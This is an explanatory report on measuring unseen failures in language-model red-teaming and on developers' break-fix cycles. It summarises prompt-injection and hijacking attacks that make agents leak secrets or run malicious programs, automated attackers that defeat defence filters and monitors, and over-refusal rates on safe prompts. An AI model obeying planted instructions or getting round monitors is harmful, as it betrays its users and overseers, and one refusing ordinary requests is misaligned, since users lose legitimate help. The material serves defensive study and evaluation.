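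In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths. It had reached 447 of them only once and another 70 twice. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about seven in a million, and by the Chao1 estimate, AFL had found 78% of the paths within its reach. After 24 hours, the chance had dropped to about eight in ten million and the estimated share had risen to 98%. A tester could reasonably have stopped there. Six more days of testing raised the share by only about two percentage points.

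AFL never crashed the library. Böhme argues that an undiscovered crash would count as an undiscovered species, so the chance of a crash on the next input is at most the chance of a new species. The rule of three gives a much tighter limit here, about five in 100 million after the first 12 hours. The path counts are more useful for deciding whether to keep testing.

In the same example, some estimates were far off. Chao1, which is supposed to give a lower bound, implied a total of about 6,370 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408, so the 12-hour figure was probably too high and the 24-hour figure was too low. One likely reason is that AFL saves inputs that reach new paths and produces variations on them, which changes its chance of hitting each path, whereas the formulas assume that this chance stays fixed.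 An extrapolation made ten minutes into the test predicted that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but it covered 83.3%.

Böhme then ran AFL ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours per run. The estimates had reasonably low bias, which shrank as AFL generated more inputs. However, the estimates covered only inputs that AFL could generate. Böhme compares this to a light trap, which will not catch insects that ignore light. Similarly, a test that uses only English prompts gives no estimate of the failures that Portuguese prompts would cause.

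### The rising cost of each discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of discoveries grows with effort. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 programs, for a total of over four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities again. But to find each additional new vulnerability in the same time, a tester had to multiply the number of machines again.

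They illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs the same fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five new critical bugs. After Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzers would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

The pattern arises when a few faults are common and very many are rare. Suppose about as many faults appear once in 1,000 inputs as once in 2,000, once in 4,000 and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then exposes roughly one more of these groups, so the total number of faults found rises by about the same amount each time. The pattern would not hold if all faults were equally likely, or if only one remained.

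Böhme and Falk estimated the results for larger numbers of machines by rescaling the times recorded in their existing runs, which assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly. Their direct count of vulnerabilities came from only 25 programs, each with a known flaw. Their much larger set of code coverage data mostly showed the same pattern, and in some programs the returns fell even faster.

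Security practitioners who discussed the result with the researchers replied that better tools change the effort required. Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that the difficulty of finding a fault depends on the tool, and that a fuzzer that takes account of the input format may quickly reach a fault that a cruder one would almost never reach. The same effect occurs in tests of language models. Microsoft's red team moved a request from text into an image and found new failures that no number of additional text prompts would have revealed.

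Continuous testing that repeats the same automated attack on an unchanged model every week will therefore soon find very few new faults. If a programme keeps finding them, the reason is probably new methods, new testers or changes in the system. The law is also somewhat reassuring for defenders, because attackers who use the same tools need the same increasing effort to find new faults, though this does not apply to attackers with better tools.

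### Forecasts of rare behaviour

An evaluation typically uses hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of a much larger test from a small one. They measured the probability that each prompt would produce the harmful behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did. That probability can be above zero even for a prompt that has not yet produced the behaviour.

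Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. For each prompt, the researchers convert the probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. A result from the theory of extreme values suggests that, for large $n$, these scores fall roughly on a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

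The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend the line to a larger $n$. For example, they can use 1,000 prompts to predict how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. However, the average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that the forecasts outside the factor of ten were often very far off.

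In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because calculating it from the model's output probabilities takes little compute. However, a model can convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

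The larger test was at most a thousand times the size of the smaller one, so nobody knows whether the line stays straight up to billions of prompts. Both tests also drew their prompts from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on real traffic after release, which would reduce the mismatch between test and use.

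Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate a different quantity, the probability that a model will misbehave in response to one fixed prompt. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces the rare behaviour more often. They then sample outputs $y$ from the copy and correct for the alteration by giving each output that shows the behaviour the weight

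$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the original model's probability of producing that output and $q(y)$ is the copy's. The average over all samples, with the other outputs counted as zero, estimates how often the original model would show the behaviour.

They checked the method on over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the training of the copy. But the two models were very small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and in that setting an event was only a particular piece of text appearing.

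Both methods require someone to define the behaviour before measuring it. They can show that a known risk is more common than a clean test suggested, but they cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Good–Turing and Chao1 do count unseen kinds of failure, but they don't identify them.

### Attackers, categories and repairs

All these estimates assume that test prompts come from the same population as prompts in real use. Attackers violate this assumption because they choose prompts deliberately. They change their approach when it fails, and once they find a prompt that works, others can copy it. A failure that was one in a million in testing can then quickly become common.

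Testers who adapt in the same way cannot use the simple formulas either. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one to the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. That trial can still provide more evidence than a large benchmark. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. To provide equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are Kaur's illustrations. To measure the real ones, testers would have to run the same campaign against models already known to be unsafe or safe, and Kaur writes that laboratories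 almost never report such results.

Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and another attack set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but it does not show how well they represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

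Sorting failures into kinds requires judgement. A fuzzer can identify a path through a program automatically, but two planted emails that each make an agent resign on its user's behalf could count as one kind of failure or two. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated system that counts "unique" vulnerabilities and scores their novelty by their distance from known examples. A different measure of distance could give the same failures different scores.

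Two reviewers can get very different estimates from the same trials and failures, depending on how they group the failures into kinds. In the example with 40 kinds seen once and 20 seen twice, suppose one reviewer decides that the 40 single failures are 20 pairs. No kind has then appeared only once, and both formulas give zero. Another reviewer decides that the 20 original pairs are 40 separate failures, so 80 kinds have appeared once and none twice. For this case Chao1 uses $f_1(f_1-1)/2$, which gives 3,160 unseen kinds.

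Capture–recapture, another method from ecology, depends on similar judgements. Suppose one team finds 30 faults, another finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's faults, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about a third of all faults. That implies about 60 faults in total, including 20 that neither team found. If both teams tend to find the same easy faults, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

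*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reports that researchers have used this method to estimate how complete a language model's security audit is. Theodoro's own experiments apply it to a related problem, estimating how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from all of its logs. Theodoro knew the true number and could check whether the method's 95% confidence interval contained it. In one set of simulations, the interval contained the true number 95% of the time when exact identifiers linked the records in different logs, but only 40% of the time when Theodoro matched records by what the action had done. In another set, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that were hardest to see. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning.

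On a live system with better-matched records, the interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs because of technical problems, and if those count as failures, the share falls to just under 90%. The method can therefore work, but the only way to tell whether to trust it is to check how the records were made. Red teams would need to check whether their testers worked independently and sorted their findings in the same way.

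Repairs also complicate the estimate, because they change the system that was tested. If developers block only the failures already found, the estimated 0.4% chance of a new kind of failure still stands. A repair that generalises will lower that chance and one that introduces new faults may raise it, but developers cannot tell from the old trials which has happened.

Results from separate rounds of testing can be pooled as long as nothing changes between rounds. Ten clean rounds of 1,000 independent trials give the same upper bound as one clean round of 10,000, 0.03%, even if they are spread over a year. If the developers change the model after every round, only the latest 1,000 trials apply directly to the current version, and the bound is 0.3%. To claim anything lower, they would need evidence that the earlier results still hold after the changes.

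## How a break-fix cycle works, from developers' own reports

A break-fix cycle changes the system after each round of testing, so developers have to check both their repairs and anything else the repairs may have affected. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described how they do this. They know far more about their systems than outsiders do, but they choose which results to publish.

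### Microsoft's Phi-3 models

In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3, a series of small language models, the smallest of which can run on a smartphone. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe the cycle behind them, which had five stages:

1. **Data.** The developers collected harmful requests with suitable answers. They began with public datasets and had GPT-4 rewrite some of the answers.
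2. **Training.** The model learned to imitate good answers, and then learned from pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. In both steps the developers mixed safety examples with ordinary ones.
3. **Benchmarks.** The developers measured the safety and general quality of each saved version. They often went back to the training stage to try another mixture of data before choosing a version to pass on.
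4. **Red teaming.** A separate team attacked the chosen version.
5. **Diagnosis.** The benchmark results and the red team's findings became a list of weaknesses for the next round.

The red team worked independently of the people who did the safety training. It took its categories of harm from a company-wide standard, so its categories did not always match those in the training data. The team could therefore find harms that the trainers had not thought to cover.

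The testers played two kinds of attacker. The low-skilled one asked directly for harmful content, and the intermediate one used well-known jailbreaks or simple encodings. Both tried single messages and conversations of five or eight turns. Software generated many of the prompts and scored the answers, and the team checked the scores by hand. None of the main scenarios included an expert attacker.

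When the red team reported a risk, the developers built a new dataset to address it, which carried the finding into the next round. They used the examples either as answers for the model to imitate or as pairs for it to compare, depending on which worked better. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same division of labour across Microsoft, where the red team only identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes.

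### The 75% reduction

After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content than before. If a model had given 40 harmful answers to 100 prompts, a 75% reduction would leave 10.

Haider and colleagues measured this on prompts the red team had used. The developers had built training data to fix the problems the red team reported, so one would expect a large fall on those prompts. A model can learn to refuse those prompts without learning to refuse a new attack, and Haider and colleagues did not report a separate result for held-out attacks.

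The comparison was also with models that had received no safety training, so the 75% combines the effect of ordinary safety training, much of it on public data, with the effect of repeating the cycle. Haider and colleagues write that the cycle reduced many more risks than a single round of training typically can. They may be right, but they did not test this by training a model on the same amount of data in one round. They also do not report the number of rounds or the results after each, so readers cannot tell whether the last round reduced the risks further.

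Phi-3's results were more modest on a benchmark of simulated conversations. When another model tried to jailbreak them, the finished Phi-3 models gave responses that were at least slightly harmful between 10.7% and 12.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for Google's Gemma and 13.0% for Meta's Llama 3, two comparable models. The cycle thus brought Phi-3 to about the level of its competitors on this test.

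Phi-3.5-MoE, the larger model that Microsoft announced in August 2024, continued to refuse harmful requests in languages other than English, but role-playing over several turns led it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in every language tested, including English. The red team already knew this general type of weakness from using multi-turn attacks on Phi-3. The result shows that a new model can still be vulnerable to a type of attack its developer knows well. It does not show that the earlier repairs had failed, because Phi-3.5-MoE is a different model.

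### False refusals in Phi-3

Haider and colleagues also tested the finished models on XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, some of which a model might refuse by mistake.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

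Phi-3-small missed only seven of the unsafe prompts, the fewest of any model in the table. But it also refused 66 of the safe ones, which many users would find irritating.

Haider and colleagues describe a trade-off between refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones, but Llama 3 did better than Phi-3-medium on both. It refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts. It also refused only six safe prompts, while Phi-3-medium refused 31. Haider and colleagues call this a slight advantage, but it seems larger than that.

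Microsoft does not give XSTest results from before the cycle. Its earlier model, Phi-2, refused three unsafe prompts and one safe prompt, which suggests that most of the false refusals came with the safety training. A cycle that feeds back only harmful answers will tend to produce more false refusals, because refusing more requests is an easy way to pass the next round.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

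In December 2025, OpenAI described a loop for its Atlas browser agent in which the automated attacker behind the resignation email does much of the testing. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against it, prioritizing the attacks that currently work. The company also studies the record of each attack for ways to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model, and other safeguards outside the model. If outsiders use a new technique against real users, OpenAI can reproduce it and put it through the same loop.

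OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because its automated attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which the company hides from the public. OpenAI hopes this will help it find attacks before anyone uses them. That is plausible for attacks that a similar model would find, but an outsider may try something that the automated attacker would never generate.

OpenAI had already released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users when it published the account. It did not report attack success rates from before or after the update, the number of attacks found or the rate of false refusals. The update changed the model and the safeguards around it, so a drop in the overall attack success rate would not have shown which change had helped.

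OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, a rival browser company, had also warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

OpenAI's later *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, a safeguard the company also applied in Atlas. It detects when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, then either asks the user or blocks the transfer. This limits the damage when an attack has already fooled the model. OpenAI writes that the model refuses anyway in most of the attacks the company knows of, but again gives no rates.

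Atlas did not last long enough to build up an extensive record of repairs. OpenAI scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that its agentic browsing would move into a new ChatGPT desktop app. The before-and-after figures OpenAI published that summer are for its underlying models.

### GPT-Red

The figures come from a successor to the Atlas attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which an attacking model and several defending models learn at the same time. In each exercise, the attacker receives a goal, such as stealing simulated private data, and a place to put its text, such as one email. It tries drafts on a defender and submits the best. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules of the exercise. The attacker earns a reward if the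 attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and still completes the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could earn the reward by doing nothing.

The break-fix cycle repeated many times within one training run. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist that strategy. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers used many defenders with different weaknesses.

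OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its GPT-5.6 model. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the work, an early version of the attacker discovered a class of attack in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, which come in the user's own message, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the best model of four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections overall.

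The Atlas account lacked before-and-after figures like these, but the tests that OpenAI kept out of training are more informative. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use, along with the whole area of agentic coding. The model resisted more than 50% of the attacks, and up to 89%, depending on the test. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors, since the researchers warn that noisy labels can keep any model from a perfect score. Even so, the measured failure rates were at least 11%, far above 0.05%.

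In another exercise, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to each model in scenarios based on a 2025 competition. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which was tested without the additional safeguards of a released product. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

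GPT-Red supplied both the training examples and most of the tests, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular. After the researchers corrected one grading error, GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack that people wrote for the 2025 competition, but those people had not been able to adapt their attacks to it. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red had succeeded in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. For example, GPT-Red could alter only one tool's response or a limited set of files in its training exercises, which leaves out attacks that depend on several separate sources.

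OpenAI reports that the training left the model's normal abilities unaffected, and that the improvement did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

### Outside testers in the cycle

Developers can also bring outsiders into the cycle. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and switch off some safeguards to examine others separately.

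They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of classifiers. Several weaknesses were in the product's configuration, where harmful material could enter or leave without passing through moderation, so testing only the model would have missed them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an emergent vulnerability in another OpenAI product, ChatGPT Agent. Its testers discovered two conventional software flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

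OpenAI concludes that continuing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". The work with the UK institute gives some reason to believe this, because the testers could check repairs and build on what they had learned. But they also had unusual access and several months, so a single audit with the same access and hours might have found many of the same faults.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

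*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed numbers than the Atlas or Phi-3 accounts. In its main scenario, the user's conversation with Google's Gemini model contains a secret such as a passport number. An attacker plants text in an email or calendar invitation without knowing the secret or what the user has said. When the user asks for a summary of the message, the attack succeeds only if Gemini uses one of its tools to send the correct secret to the attacker.

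The researchers used automated methods to write the planted text. One method explored many variations and kept the most promising, another used a second model to suggest improvements, and a third added random pieces of text. The researchers refined each attack on one set of simulated conversations, then measured its success on others. Developing a highly successful attack against Gemini 2.0 with no defences cost less than $10.

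To repair the model, Gemini's developers generated many thousands of successful attacks across a wide range of tools. To get examples of good behaviour to train on, they added a warning about private information to the prompt and kept only the answers in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They used these examples, together with reinforcement learning, to train Gemini 2.5. The training data included attacks on the email tool but none on the calendar tool, so they could use the calendar tool as a held-out test.

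The table gives the success rate of the best attack that each method found for stealing passport numbers.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search through variations | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Suggestions from a second model | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random pieces of text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

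Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points across the six pairs, from about 89% to 42%. The average fall was 47 points for the calendar as well as for email, which suggests that the training carried over to a tool it had not included.

However, an attacker can choose the best method, and the average doesn't show how well that method still worked. Against the calendar tool, the search through variations succeeded 94.6% of the time. It needed 2,160 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5, half as many as on Gemini 2.0. By that measure, the repair had not made the strongest calendar attack any harder to find.

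The researchers had also run a static attack set of 1,799 prompts, which used tools left out of the training and attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate on this set fell from 92% to 18%. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in many ways besides this training, and the researchers did not publish results for a version of 2.5 without it. But they had been running such attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. In that time the models became much more capable without becoming similarly robust, and some became easier to attack. This makes it more likely that the training caused at least some of the improvement, but does not establish how much.

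Shi and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public ranking of chatbots, which they take as evidence that the repair did little harm. Such a ranking would probably not detect an agent that had started to ignore legitimate instructions in its user's email. Shi and colleagues also used the same attack methods in training and testing, and they say any protection against other methods can't be quantified. It takes controlled experiments to establish whether such repairs stop new types of attack.

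### The comparison missing from developers' reports

These accounts are good evidence that particular attacks existed and that later versions resisted them better. They are weaker evidence that repeating the cycle caused the improvement, because each company changed the training data, the amount of training and often the model itself at the same time.

A fair test would give two copies of one model the same amount of training on the same number of attacks. The developers would collect all the attacks for the first copy at the start. For the second, they would collect them in, say, five batches, each directed at the latest repaired version. New testers would then attack both copies. If the second copy did better, the reason would be that repairs had exposed weaknesses nobody could see in the original.

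None of the companies reports such a test. Wallace and colleagues come closest, with a smaller experiment that trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: one that stayed fixed, one that stayed fixed but could refine its attacks on the defender, and one that kept learning. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. This supports continuous testing, but the learning attacker also became more skilled, so part of the benefit may have come from stronger attacks, which might have helped at any stage.

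A company can describe the attacks it has fixed and leave out those it has not, often for good security reasons. Its published success rates may therefore be accurate and still make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

### Which failures to repair first

In a productive round, red teams will find more failures than developers can repair at once. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start from the harm that could result and work backwards to the attack. They also argue that the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

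In the Atlas loop, OpenAI prioritizes attacks that currently work, which makes sense for training because a model learns little from attacks it already resists. But developers also need to rank failures by severity, since an attack that deletes a bookmark half the time matters less than one that transfers money once in a hundred attempts.

The ranking can be wrong when faults interact. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless until the testers added a third step. Developers therefore have reason to keep a record of minor faults and reconsider them together, particularly after the system gains a new tool.

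### Repairs in the model and around it

Training the model can make it resist many variations of an attack, including some that nobody has tried. But training can also change the model's other behaviour, and it isn't guaranteed to work. A repair outside the model is usually narrower and easier to check. For example, when Microsoft's red team found an outdated component in a video service, the developers updated it and isolated it from the network.

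The Gemini tests show how training and a prompt warning can work together. The strongest calendar attack succeeded 94.6% of the time on the newly trained Gemini 2.5. When the researchers added the warning about private information to the model's prompt, the success rate fell to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on the older Gemini 2.0, so in this case a few sentences in the prompt achieved much more than the training did.

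The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues add that the warning may be overfitted to their simple setting, in which the attacker needs only one further action from the model. A broader fix to the model and a narrow restriction around it fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both.

### Regression tests and held-out attacks

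A regression test repeats old attacks to check that an earlier repair still works. The Phi-3 result is best understood as one. It shows that the models had come to resist most of what the red team had tried, but that about a quarter of the harmful answers remained. Developers also need to repeat their tests of ordinary tasks and false refusals.

The newer a held-out attack is, the more it reveals. The Gemini researchers held out conversations and a tool, and OpenAI held out datasets and a whole area of use, but the attack methods were largely familiar in both cases. An attack from a person or program that had no part in the repairs would be a better test for unknown unknowns.

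Held-out attacks also stop being an independent test once developers adjust the training in response to which ones succeed. The attacks have then influenced the repair, even if the developers never train on them directly. Developers can keep them as regression tests, but they need new held-out attacks for the next round.

### Stopping rules

Microsoft's published rule is to continue the cycle "until the system is robust to a wide range of attacks". It doesn't specify how wide the range or how robust the system must be. Bullwinkel and colleagues also give an economic goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This is easier to apply if testers record the money, queries and skill each successful attack required. A system clearly misses the goal if a $10 attack can steal many people's passport numbers.

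The UK institute's rapid testing with OpenAI ended near such a point. By then, finding an attack that worked across many harmful requests and evaded all the moderation required sophisticated techniques. The search also set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This is a useful criterion, but it depends on the monitoring still working after release and on attackers having nowhere else to practise.

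A team may prefer a statistical rule, such as stopping after the first round without a failure. Repetition makes this rule less reliable than it looks. If a system fails in 0.6% of trials, it has about a 5% chance of passing 500 independent trials without a failure. Suppose the team makes five rounds of repairs that achieve nothing, and tests the system after each. The chance of at least one clean round is then

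$$1-0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

The team would stop at that round and credit the last repair. To avoid this, it can set aside a final test before the cycle begins, with a set size and passing score, and use it only when the team believes the work is finished. If the system fails, the developers will have found something to repair and will need a new final test.

OpenAI intends its loop to continue indefinitely, but it still has to decide when each version is good enough to release. A continuous programme therefore needs a stopping rule for each release and a rule for when to withdraw or restrict a version already in use.

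## Experiments that test the same defence with fixed and with adaptive attacks

When developers change a system and its tests at the same time, nobody can tell how much each change affected the result. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the defence constant and changing only the attacker. They run a fixed set of attacks, let an adaptive attacker work on the same system, and compare the success rates. If the adaptive attacker succeeds more often, the fixed set made the defence look stronger than it was. Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 suggest that this happens, since a fixed list of prompts made the model look far more robust than new attacks did.

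The two rates can also differ because the adaptive attacker may start with newer attacks, make more attempts or know more about the defence, or because the researchers may give it more vulnerable cases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much the number of attempts can matter. An earlier study had sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model once each, and reported that the model complied with 31% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times with the same wording, at a setting that makes answers more random, and the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88%, also counting the best of about 50 tries. The two studies used different automated judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

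These problems affect measurements of how vulnerable a system is. They matter less when testers only want to know whether a weakness exists, because one working attack proves that it does.

### The US government's agent-hijacking study

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, describes an early experiment of this kind. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor.

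CAISI used AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task for its user and comes across planted text that directs it to a malicious one. A red team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks, then tested them on other workspace tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack 81%.

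The team held some tasks out, so the high rate cannot be due to attacks that worked only on the tasks they were written for. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about where the agent is used. But CAISI does not report how many people took part, how long they worked or how many attacks they discarded. Unlike the new attacks, the older ones were already public and nobody had designed them for this model, so the 70-point difference combines the effect of using new attacks with the effect of tailoring them to the model.

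In a second test, CAISI varied only the number of attempts and kept the attacks and the defence the same. The five malicious tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for single attempts and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each independent try, practically all of them would have worked within 25 tries. Some attacks must therefore have failed almost every time, while others worked easily.

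The success rates in CAISI's tests also varied widely by task. Downloading and running a malicious program was among the tasks that succeeded more often, and it is one of the most dangerous because it can enable many other attacks. Mass data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because it would do great damage.

### Twelve published defences

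*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on a larger scale. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of the defences add instructions or reminders to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and some filter what the model reads. Two others rely on a test meant to be kept secret from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

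For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed. One was a search program in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Another used reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. A third used the target model's internal calculations. The researchers also held a competition for human attackers, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited errors in the automatic scoring.

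The results for two of the models show why a static score can mislead. The static columns give the success rate of one standard AgentDojo attack, and the search columns give the share of scenarios in which the search program found a working attack. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
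|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None added | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by its source) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
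| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The standard attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence. A developer who installed any of the seven defences and ran only the static test would have seen no successful attacks and might have credited the new defence. Under the search, PromptGuard made no difference on this model, while Spotlighting and PIGuard each reduced the success rate by more than 25 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

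PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work would be hard to use, and loosening it would probably let more attacks through.

The static and search columns count different things. The search succeeds in a scenario if any of up to 800 queries works, and even an attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each query would succeed more often than not in 800 tries. However, the median successful search took only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, so rare luck cannot explain most of the difference between the columns.

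Tests of MELON also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions in the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of this method, and in 95% when the attacker knew it in full. Keeping the method secret therefore gave only limited protection.

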